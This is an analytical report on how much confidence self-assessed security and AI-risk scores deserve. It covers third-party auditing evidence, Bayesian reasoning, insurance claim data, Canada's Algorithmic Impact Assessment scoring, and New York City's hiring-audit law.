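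On balance, the Pentagon had good reason to delay Phase II, but it has left itself with too little checking. It could cheaply assess 300 contractors chosen at random to estimate the share with seriously inflated scores to within about six percentage points. This would cost about $9.3 million at the Pentagon's own estimate of the assessor's fee. The "select" assessments it plans won't reveal that share if inspectors choose companies they already suspect. The task force could use the random sample to decide whether to restart outside assessments for everyone, for a few kinds of work, or not at all.

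### Reviewing the systems that matter most

In 2023 the British government introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which independent reviewers check departments' assessments of their own critical computer systems. A department first identifies its essential services and the systems they depend on, then assesses those systems against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's security experts. The reviewers examine the evidence behind the department's answers, and the department draws up a plan to fix the gaps.

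The National Audit Office (2025) reported in *Government cyber resilience* that the reviews of 58 critical systems had found significant gaps. Several basic controls, including keeping track of equipment, monitoring for attacks and planning how to respond to them, were at low levels of maturity across departments. A department that doesn't know what equipment it has can't reliably say whether all of it is secure, so poor tracking casts doubt on many of its other answers.

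The 58 systems weren't a random sample, so we can't use the figure to judge how secure the average government computer is. The reviewers looked where a failure would do the most harm, which is sensible when there are few of them, but it leaves every other system unchecked. The audit office also reported that departments had at least 228 ageing "legacy" systems in March 2024, and that the government didn't know how vulnerable they were to attack.

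GovAssure keeps the self-assessment, which is useful because staff know where their systems are. A reviewer who starts with their answers and evidence can spend the time testing claims instead of locating systems. The reviewer can also compare the staff's ratings with the review's findings. If a department's staff rated backups correctly but logging far too high, next year's reviewer knows to check logging first. The Pentagon could make the same comparison by recording the score each contractor gave itself just before the outside assessment.

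### What happens when companies choose and pay their auditors

All of this assumes that the checker tells the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested that assumption in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose a client.

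The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff visited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust from their chimneys. The repeat measurements indicated that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, a pattern unlikely to occur in real emissions. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator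 to learn how much they emitted.

This is unusually good evidence, because plants got the new system at random and someone measured their actual pollution separately. It has two limits. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the rechecks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. And a second person can repeat a pollution reading, whereas two honest security assessors may disagree about whether a policy is good enough.

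Under CMMC, the contractor picks an assessment firm from an online marketplace and pays it, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. As safeguards, the firms need accreditation, have to pass a government assessment of their own security and must follow a code of conduct. Judging by CyberSheath's survey, some contractors do fail their assessments. But Gujarat's auditors also had rules to follow, and a contractor that dislikes a strict assessor can hire another one next time. If the Pentagon restarts Phase II, it could assign assessors at random from those available and have government staff repeat a small share of the assessments.

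Another idea regulators can borrow from Gujarat, at almost no cost, is to check whether results cluster just on the passing side of a threshold. A defence contractor needs 88 points to be allowed to finish some requirements after its assessment. If far more contractors report 88 or 89 than 86 or 87, some may have chosen their answers to reach the score they needed. Others may simply have stopped improving once they reached it, so a cluster justifies an inspection but doesn't prove cheating.

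### How a weak certificate can attract the wrong companies

A certificate can mislead even if the auditor falsifies nothing. TRUSTe, an American company, licensed a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, compared sites with and without the seal in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

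Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager for a deal are the ones the other side should least want. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 10,000 websites are untrustworthy, and that half of those apply for a seal, compared with one in ten honest sites. The certifier then has 150 untrustworthy applicants and 970 honest ones. If it accepts everyone, 13% of certified sites are untrustworthy, compared with under 2% of the rest. If it rejects nine in ten of the untrustworthy applicants, the share falls to 1.5%, and the seal becomes a good sign. A certificate's value therefore depends heavily on which applicants the certifier turns away.

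The real comparison supports this. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value. The difference for TRUSTe also remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so it doesn't just reflect the kind of website that buys a seal. However, his study depends on SiteAdvisor's judgement of which sites are untrustworthy, and it can't show that the TRUSTe seal made any site worse. SiteAdvisor rated nearly 95% of the sites with that seal as trustworthy.

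In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that, between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Where a review was skipped, the seal was at best evidence about an earlier version of the website.

A customer can ask a certifier what share of applicants it rejects or sends back for repairs. A low share might only mean that applicants prepare well, as many CMMC contractors do. But if a certifier has never failed anyone or won't disclose the share, its certificate deserves little more trust than the applicant's own word.

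### Overseeing the overseers

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) survey audit systems in older fields such as finance, the environment and health for lessons about auditing AI. They find that these systems differ a great deal in who the auditor is, how the auditor gets access and what happens after the audit. They conclude that requiring audits will not by itself make the developers and users of AI accountable, because the results depend on how lawmakers design the system around the audits.

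One of their proposals is an independent board to set standards for auditors and oversee their work. Another is a national incident reporting system, so that auditors can investigate products that seem to be hurting people. Incident reports would also be useful in security, where they would help check the assessor as well as the contractor. If attackers break into a contractor with a perfect score through an account without multifactor login, an investigator can go back to the assessment and find out who approved the answer about multifactor login.

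Raji and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to audit companies that haven't invited them. An auditor hired by a company usually gets better access but has to agree on the scope with it. A journalist or university researcher can ask any question but may see only what an ordinary user sees. Raji and colleagues argue that outsiders' access needs legal support, since a company can otherwise refuse them data or threaten to sue.

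These proposals rest mostly on experience in other fields, and it isn't obvious how well they transfer to AI. A developer may change its model several times between inspections, whereas a factory's chimney stays the same. Auditors therefore need to record which version they tested and keep the inputs and outputs so that others can repeat the test.

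## Deciding how much confidence a score deserves

A buyer who receives a supplier's security score usually can't repeat the assessment, and neither can a board member who receives one from the company's managers. They can still judge how much the score should change their minds. That depends on how likely they thought the organization was to be secure before they saw the score, and on how much more often secure organizations get such a score than insecure ones.

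### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer has 1,000 suppliers, of which 400 are sound. 95% of the sound suppliers report a pass, and because nobody checks the answers, so do 70% of the unsound ones. The buyer receives 380 passes from sound suppliers and 420 from unsound ones, so 380 / 800, or 47.5%, of the suppliers that pass are sound. A pass therefore raises the buyer's estimate that a supplier is sound only slightly from the initial 40%.

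Now suppose someone checks the answers, and only 15% of the unsound suppliers still pass. The buyer receives 90 passes from unsound suppliers instead of 420, and the share of passing suppliers that are sound rises to 380 / 470, or about 81%. An unchecked pass multiplies the odds of soundness by 95 / 70, or about 1.4, and a checked pass multiplies them by 95 / 15, or about 6.3.

| Suppliers that are sound | Sound, given an unchecked pass | Sound, given a checked pass |
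|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 41% |
| 40% | 47.5% | 81% |
| 80% | 84% | 96% |

In the bottom row, an unchecked pass raises the buyer's confidence only from 80% to 84%. In the top row, even a supplier with a checked pass is probably unsound, because so few suppliers were sound to begin with.

A self-reported failure is more informative than a self-reported pass. In the unchecked case, 20 sound suppliers and 180 unsound ones report a failure, so a supplier that reports one has only a 10% chance of being sound. A buyer can reasonably take a reported failure seriously even while giving little weight to a reported pass.

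A second passing score adds less evidence than it seems to. One from a separate unchecked assessment, with errors independent of the first, would raise the buyer's estimate from 47.5% to 55%. The estimate should stay at 47.5% if the second score came from a dashboard that reused the same answers.

Buyers never know these rates exactly, but a rough range is often enough. If between 50% and 90% of unsound suppliers would report a pass, a passing supplier has a 41% to 56% chance of being sound. A buyer who feels 90% sure that the supplier is sound has false confidence anywhere in that range.

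### Do questionnaire answers predict insurance claims?

Insurance brokers can test whether companies with good scores have fewer incidents, because they hold their clients' questionnaires and claims. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers with American claims and notices of possible claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the share of companies answering no that had a claim by the share of companies answering yes that had one. A ratio above 1 means that companies that reported having the control were less likely to have a claim.

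The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, on the assumption that both describe the same companies.

| Control | Companies answering yes | Ratio | Claims after a yes, compared with average | Claims after a no, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 | 0.85 times | 4.7 times |
| Central control of administrator rights on computers | 35% | 2.92 | 0.44 times | 1.3 times |
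| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 0.53 times | 1.15 times |
| Practice phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 0.92 times | 1.6 times |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, and Marsh McLennan recommends it as a priority. But a buyer learns little from a supplier's yes, because 96% of companies say the same, and their claims are only 15% below average. A no is a serious warning. The one-week target has a much lower ratio, yet a yes to it is far better news because most companies can't give one. (The 5.58 also depends on the few companies that answered no, so a handful of claims could change it a lot.)

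Multifactor login did surprisingly badly. Companies that required it for remote access had somewhat fewer claims than those that didn't (a ratio of 1.25), but companies that required it for administrators or for their most sensitive data had slightly more (0.85 and 0.84). Only companies that answered yes to all three questions had clearly fewer claims (1.44). Yet *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, cites a study of Microsoft accounts that found multifactor login cut the risk of a compromised account by about 99%.

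The review suggests that companies lose some of the benefit when they introduce the control unevenly, and that Marsh's large clients may face attackers skilled enough to get around it. False answers could also contribute. Suppose a control halves the yearly chance of a claim from 4% to 2%, but half the companies that say they have it don't. Companies answering yes would then have a 3% chance of a claim, and the ratio would be 1.33 instead of 2.

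Insurers' own decisions can distort the ratios too. In *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to American insurance regulators, Seymour and Woods (2024) point out that insurers who notice a risk avoid the companies that have it or make them add controls. So a company that still got insurance without multifactor login may have been unusually safe in other ways.

The biggest difficulty is that well-run companies tend to have many controls at once, and Marsh McLennan tested each control separately. According to the review, for example, 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor login doesn't help a company restore its files, so having it was probably a sign that the company was better prepared in general.

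Confounding can also make security look less effective than it is. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can give spurious results. A large bank, for instance, may spend more on security than a bakery and still suffer more attacks because it has more to steal.

If suppliers that answer yes to a question have fewer claims, a buyer can use the answer without knowing why. But the link may not last once companies know that buyers look for a yes. In Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Marsh thinks rehearsals help by prompting better security habits, though careful companies may simply be more likely to rehearse. If every buyer started asking for rehearsals, careless companies would hold quick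 ones, and a yes would be weaker evidence of good security.

Some answers have already lost value in this way. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of companies with a target time for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% in two years. A target also shows only what a company intends to do, so a buyer would learn more by asking how long the last ten fixes took.

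Questions about how widely a company uses a control still distinguish one company from another. Marsh found that each 25-percentage-point rise in the share of computers running endpoint detection, software that watches for signs of an attack, was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If those steps compound, a company with full coverage has about a 27% lower chance of a breach than one that covers a quarter of its computers, though both could truthfully say that they use the software.

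### Ratings based on outside scans

Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan the parts of a company's network that are visible from the internet and turn the results into a rating. The company doesn't fill in the answers, so it can't overstate them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study by Bitsight and Marsh in which Bitsight's overall rating was the strongest predictor of claims between 2018 and 2021, followed by how quickly companies fixed known flaws. A similar study published by SecurityScorecard, *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, also ranked the speed of fixes second.

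The rating firms sell the product they were testing, but insurance claims are fairly hard to fudge, and it is encouraging that two separate sets of scans agree. Even so, the best predictor in a study may be weak. The insurer Coalition found that customers with an unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. If the usual chance is 2% a year, theirs is about 2.7%, so nearly all of them will make no claim that year.

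A company's size may matter more than anything in its rating. The broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the strongest predictor of claims. A study of web hosting providers found that the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and that adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Hosting providers are unusual, and abuse of a network isn't the same as a costly breach, but a buyer should still compare a supplier's rating with those of companies of similar size.

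Scans also miss whatever is inside the network, such as untested backups. Questionnaires cover the whole company but rely on its own answers, so it makes sense to use both and look for contradictions. If a supplier says it fixes serious flaws within a week, and a scan finds one that is six months old, the buyer has found a false answer with little effort and has reason to doubt the others.

### Cyber Essentials and the companies that enrol

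Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for having a short list of basic protections. In a 2024 speech, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. She said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security, according to the UK government's text of the speech. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained that the figure came from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies a certificate.

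The figure does not prove that the scheme caused the difference. Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Such a small group probably isn't typical. The difference may come from selection, if the firms that enrol are more careful and would have had fewer incidents even without a certificate.

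Suppose certified organisations make 2.5 times fewer claims because they were more careful to begin with, another 2.5 times fewer because they are smaller than the others in the comparison, and 2 times fewer because of the scheme. Together, these invented figures give 12.5 times fewer claims, a 92% reduction. The scheme itself would only halve claims, though that is still well worth having. Claims may also be lower because some certified firms forget that they have a free policy.

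A laboratory-style estimate makes the Cyber Essentials controls look even more effective. Researchers imagined four companies and picked 200 known software flaws at random, 137 of which could have affected those companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. But the researchers assumed that companies install fixes promptly, which many don't, and real attackers don't choose flaws at random. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the real protection is likely to be well below that figure.

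If careful firms enrol in a certification scheme and careless ones don't, a certificate helps a buyer identify careful firms even if the scheme changes nothing about them. (With the TRUSTe privacy seal, careless firms were the more likely to enrol.) But once a buyer demands the certificate from every supplier, careless firms will get one too, and the buyer can count only on whatever improvement the scheme itself produces. The British government already demands the certificate for certain contracts. It could measure that improvement by offering free certification to a random half of a large group of interested firms and comparing the two halves' incidents a year later.

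### Why a number outweighs a paragraph

Even a reader who knows that a score is weak evidence may give it too much weight. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people chose between options with different strengths. The researchers randomly varied which quality they expressed as a number and which in words, symbols or bars.

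In one experiment, people chose between a cheap three-star hotel and an expensive five-star one. When the rating was shown as a number and the price as a row of dollar signs, 51.6% picked the expensive hotel. When the price was shown as a number and the rating as a row of stars, 33.0% did.

Another experiment showed more clearly that numbers distorted people's choices. Participants decided which of two engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. The share who chose the engineer more likely to advance was 27.9% when both chances were given as numbers and 32.7% when both were given in words, which was not a significant difference. The share rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was. Participants had a key that translated each phrase into its percentage, so they had the same information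 in every case.

The effect persisted when money was at stake. Participants hired a worker for a trivia game after seeing the candidates' scores in two other games, and earned a bonus for each question the worker answered correctly. They earned 6% less when only the less useful score was given as a number.

Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easy to compare. When they replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68, the effect disappeared. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, and actual mathematical skill gave no clear protection. This is a little worrying for boards, because their members tend to be comfortable with numbers.

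Most participants were members of the public or online workers, and none were directors reading a risk report. The numbers were as accurate as the words, so the experiments measured how much weight people give to a number, not whether they believe a false one. Still, a board that sees "security maturity: 87%" above a paragraph about untested backups will probably give the paragraph too little weight. Managers could put the weakness in numbers too, for example "backups tested: 0 of 12", since the distortion came from mixing numbers with words.

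People also gain confidence from knowing that an audit has taken place. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits are often rituals that produce comfort. Auditors of large organisations tend to examine controls more than the work itself. For example, they check whether a procedure exists and whether staff keep records of following it. A director who learns that the audit went well may think someone has inspected the backups, when the auditor only read the backup policy.

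The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people but could not have shown them that they were wrong. Sound and unsound systems are equally likely to pass such an assessment, so by Bayes' rule a pass shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the system is sound. A board can look for this by counting how many assessments from the past five years changed a decision. If none did, either the company was in excellent shape throughout or the assessments couldn't detect its problems.

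### How New South Wales came to rely on unchecked scores

In October 2020 the New South Wales government told its agencies that its cyber security office, Cyber Security NSW, would start auditing their self-assessments in 2020-21 and report the results to department heads. The office's funding rose from about A$5 million a year to A$60 million over three years. By February 2023 it had not carried out any of these audits, the Audit Office of New South Wales found in *Cyber Security NSW* (2023).

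The self-assessments were "the only measure" of how mature the government's cyber security was, and no other body had the job of routinely checking them. The office had good reason to doubt them. In 2021, the state's auditors had found that none of the nine agencies they examined could support all its ratings with evidence, and a consultant the office had hired found that agencies did their assessments in different ways.

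Ministers could end up with an unreliable picture even if nobody lied. Each agency was responsible for its own security, and the cyber office collected the results. An agency could assume that the office would check its answers, while the office could assume that the agency head had checked them before signing. Readers saw the statewide figures as official government statistics, but the evidence for them was still the opinion of the staff who had filled in the forms.

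The auditors said it was neither reasonable nor feasible for the office to check every agency. They suggested checking the riskiest agencies, partly because the others would then take more care. One senior official told them that agencies are more likely to comply if "someone might be looking over their shoulder".

By 2024 the office had started asking agencies what assurance they had for their answers. Most had no independent assurance, about a fifth relied on an internal audit, and about a fifth had independent assurance. The office now knows which answers nobody has checked, though asking doesn't make the answers more accurate.

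Reporting also became less clear in 2024 because more departments combined their agencies' results. The cyber office received 66 reports covering 177 agencies, down from 110 reports in 2023. The NSW Audit Office warned that a combined report can hide a weak agency. It also found that agencies had not told their own audit and risk committees about 39 of the 152 serious risks they reported to the cyber office. Committee members may have felt confident only because nobody had told them about these risks.

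For 12 risks, agencies described their safeguards in their reports as "substantially effective" but left the risk rating as high as it had been without them. A recipient can spot this kind of contradiction just by reading the report.

A parliamentary committee asked the federal government to consider external checks on its agencies' self-assessments, according to iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity*.

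### Measuring false confidence before a test

An organisation can measure its false confidence by writing down predictions before an independent test. In an invented example, a company is about to have outsiders test 40 randomly chosen controls. Beforehand, its security team writes down the probability that each control will pass.

| Team's prediction | Controls | Expected passes | Actual passes |
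|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 40 | 33 | 27 |

The team expected 82.5% of the controls to pass, and 67.5% did, so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. Nearly all of the error came from the 20 controls it was surest about, which it had given a 95% chance of passing. If those predictions had been right and the controls independent, the chance of six or more failures would have been about 3 in 10,000. The real chance is higher because controls often fail together, for instance when one neglected server affects several, but the team should still examine why it was so sure. Until it has a better record, the board could treat the team's 95% as about 70%.

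The board should make predictions too. If the engineers expect 70% of the controls to pass, their manager expects 80% and the directors expect 95%, most of the false confidence is arising as information passes from the engineers to the board, and retraining the engineers won't help. The company could also ask directors for predictions before and after they see the dashboard. If the dashboard raises their confidence but doesn't bring their predictions closer to the results, it is reassuring them without informing them.

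People will predict honestly only if a low prediction can't hurt them. The company can collect predictions anonymously, or reward accuracy with a rule such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the prediction and the result, so lower scores are better. A 95% prediction scores 0.05², or 0.0025, if the control passes and 0.95², or about 0.90, if it fails. Under this rule, people get the best average score by writing down what they believe. The tests must also be hard enough that weak controls fail, since a tester who only reads policies will make an overconfident team look well informed.

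### Questions to ask about a score

Most recipients won't have a record of predictions to consult, but they can ask whoever sent the score a few questions.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Which systems does the score cover, and on what date? | "The whole company", with no list and no date |
| Who answered the questions, and who checked the answers? | The same person, or "the software calculated it" |
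| Which answers did someone test, and how many were wrong? | None, or only the ones that the supplier picked |
| How many organisations like this one get a lower score? | Hardly any, or nobody knows |
| What are the worst two results behind the total? | "Nothing significant" |
| What has changed since the assessment? | "Nothing", from a company that has just moved its data to a new provider |
| What did the last poor result lead you to do? | There has never been a poor result |

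The questions about tests and about other organisations' scores matter most, because the answers help the recipient estimate how often an unsound organisation would get the same score. If the sender can answer neither, the recipient should assume that most unsound organisations would have passed too. A buyer who was 40% sure of a supplier before the score arrived should still be less than 50% sure, and should ask for some evidence before handing over anything valuable.

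## Choosing and using AI risk self-assessment tools

A company that wants to assess the risks of its AI can choose from many free questionnaires, frameworks and test kits, several of them published by governments. What happens to the answers varies a great deal. A Canadian government department has to publish its answers, and often has to have an outside expert review them first, while a company that fills in the EU's checklist can keep its answers private.

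### Five tools and what they produce

The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) was published in July 2020. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission wrote it as a list of questions under seven headings, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. It came out four years before the EU's AI Act, so a good ALTAI result doesn't show that a system complies with the Act.

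Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022. Users complete a checklist about their processes and run software tests on the model, for instance to see whether it makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. The tests are an advantage because they can contradict what the company believes, but the company still chooses the test data. The original tests suit models that classify or predict from tables and images, and a companion kit called Moonshot covers chatbots and other systems built on language models.

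The UK government published a draft of AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool mainly for smaller businesses, in November 2024. Its questions cover how a company manages AI in general, such as whether it keeps an up-to-date record of the AI systems it uses. A company could answer them all well and still have a dangerous system.

The US agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework sets out what an organisation should do under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), but it has no official score. Consultants and researchers have built scored questionnaires on top of it, so a company that advertises a "NIST score" for its AI is using a scoring rule that NIST didn't write.

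Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the only one of the five that is compulsory, and only for federal institutions.

| Tool | Who answers | Evidence required | Result | Who sees it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | A team in the organisation | None | A chart of seven ratings, with advice | Whoever the organisation chooses | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department responsible for the system | Documents, on request | One of four impact levels | The public | Expert review from Level II upwards |
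| AI Verify | The company that owns the system | Documents and test results | A report | Whoever the company chooses | Optional |
| AI Management Essentials (2024 draft) | Someone who knows how the company runs its AI | None | A rating and advice, planned for the final version | Whoever the company chooses | None |
| Tools built on NIST's framework | Usually the organisation's own staff | Depends on the tool | Often a maturity level | Usually managers | Usually none |

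### How Canada calculates an impact level

The scoring rule for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is public, as are many of the completed assessments. The tool, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department has taken to reduce that risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers add up to at most 77.

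If the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum, the raw score stands. If it is 80% or more, the raw score falls by 15%. The department then looks up the resulting percentage:

| Score | Impact level |
|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | I (little to none) |
| 26% to 50% | II (moderate) |
| 51% to 75% | III (high) |
| 76% to 100% | IV (very high) |

Suppose a system has a raw score of 98 points, which is 58% of 169 and puts it in Level III. Enough mitigation points reduce the score by 15%, to 83.3 points (98 × 0.85), or 49.3%, which puts the system in Level II. The reduction is 15% of the raw score, not 15 percentage points. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases confirms this, since a raw score of 54 became 46, and 54 × 0.85 is 45.9.

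The deduction lowers the level only for systems in the lower part of a band. A system drops below Level III if its raw score is between 51% and about 59%, and below Level IV if it is between 76% and about 88%.

Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but the 80% threshold means a single mitigation point can decide the level. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department with 61 points gets no deduction and one with 62 gets the full 15%. The deduction also doesn't depend on which points the department earned. Consultations are worth only 10 points, so a department that consulted nobody but earned every other point would have 67, or 87%, and would still get the deduction.

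The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments using its self-assessment tool to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This rule is properly cautious for mitigation questions, but not for risk questions, where it counts an unknown risk as a small one. Suppose a system would score 90 raw points (53%, Level III) if its team could answer every risk question, but the team can't answer questions that would have added 8 of those points. The system then scores 82 points (49%, Level II), and the team has fewer obligations because it knows less about the system. A designer copying this tool should reverse the rule for risk questions.

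### What a lower level allows

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out what each level requires. Its 2023 text included these differences between Levels II and III.

| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Who may make the final decision | The system, without direct human involvement | A human |
| Who must approve the system | No one in particular | The deputy head, the department's top official |
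| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and completed courses |
| Plans for when the system is unavailable | None required | Required |

The first row matters most to the people affected. If the system with 58% decides on benefit claims, one more mitigation point could allow it to refuse a claim without a human deciding.

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), narrowed the gap a little. Level II systems would need an assistant deputy minister's approval, and staff would be able to override the systems' decisions. But the draft still required a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper from November, describes the rule the same way.

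### Who checks the Canadian answers

From Level II upwards, at least one outside expert must review the system before it goes into use, and at Level IV at least two must. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewers first compare the department's answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department must also publish the review or a plain-language summary. Most self-assessments get much less checking than this.

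However, the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that departments should address, for example by paying the reviewer's institution instead. Reviewers also don't have to repeat the department's tests.

Level I systems need no review, so the answers that most need checking, those that make a risky system look harmless, don't have to be checked. The mitigation deduction can also remove the need for review. A system with 48 raw points scores 28% and needs a review, but 62 mitigation points lower its score to 24%, which is Level I, and no outsider has to check the mitigation answers.

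One published case came close to the threshold for a review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used in employment insurance show a raw score of 30 and no deduction. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126, which would make the tool's score 24%. On that scale, three more points would have raised it to 26% and triggered a review. An outsider would want to read the low-scoring answers carefully, although the narrow margin doesn't mean anyone lowered the score to avoid a review.

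Because departments publish their answers, outsiders can check them. In the pay-case assessment, Public Services and Procurement Canada rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the assistant helps staff decide what public servants are owed. In its explanation, the department wrote about cost savings and better service. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, on the grounds that staff would have less dull work to do. Both explanations seem to be about the benefits of the project, while the questions are about the effects of the decisions. The department may have had better reasons that it didn't write down, and harsher answers would probably have added only a few points and left the system in Level II.

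The World Privacy Forum (2024), an American research group, reported that departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024. That number doesn't show whether departments had few systems that needed an assessment or were slow to publish. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that the value of impact assessments depends on the institution's incentives and how it conducts the assessments.

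### What studies of the tools have found

Kim and colleagues found that most existing approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are easy to use or have the intended effect, such as finding problems in a system. They also describe NIST's framework and algorithmic impact assessments as meant mainly for internal use. Their own framework has been through two trials and six expert interviews, which they call early validation. This evidence is modest, but many governments have offered less for their own tools.

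The advice in the tools can also be wrong. In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum published *Risky Analysis*, a review of 18 governance tools from around the world, which the group revisits in *AI Governance on the Ground*. More than a third of the tools mentioned or recommended at least one method that the reviewers considered faulty. One was the "four-fifths" rule from American employment law, the same 80% line that the hypothetical retailer used to compare shortlisting rates for women and men. The reviewers objected to tools that offer this rule as a general test of fairness outside its legal setting. The review is now three years old and some of the tools have changed, so it is best read as history. Its warning is still useful, though, because an official logo on a tool doesn't mean that anyone has tested its methods.

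Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 AI auditing tools and interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build auditing tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes. Only 45 of the 390, including incident databases and hotlines, were for discovering harms. Auditors often had to adapt existing tools or build their own.

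This imbalance matters for self-assessment because a company can run every fairness test in its kit without learning that its chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in debt. To find out, it needs complaints from users or a conversation with a debt charity. The study has a limited view of the field, since its authors recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and searched mostly in English. They finished collecting tools in September 2023, before many of the newer test kits for language models came out.

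Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which compares impact assessments in several fields, warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics". It presents assessment as a way for people to measure and contest harms, which they can't do if the company writes the questions, answers them and keeps the results to itself.

Organisations can also have too many tools. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on pilots of the country's assessment of how algorithms affect fundamental rights. Its recommendations include clarifying how this assessment relates to risk, compliance and conformity assessments, and increasing sharing between public bodies, since several municipalities may use the same algorithm. Sharing would save a lot of work, but it could spread mistakes, as compliance software does.

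### New York's hiring law and the missing audits

New York City tried to replace self-assessment with independent audits for one kind of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before using it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of different racial and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no passing mark, so a tool with very unequal results can satisfy it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

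Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices for 13.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools. Others may use them in a way that the law doesn't cover, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether this is the case. A company can decide that its recruiters make the final decision, skip the audit and publish nothing. Its website then looks no different from that of a company that uses no AI or one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The reports that do appear may also be unrepresentative,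 since an employer with an embarrassing audit has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't apply.

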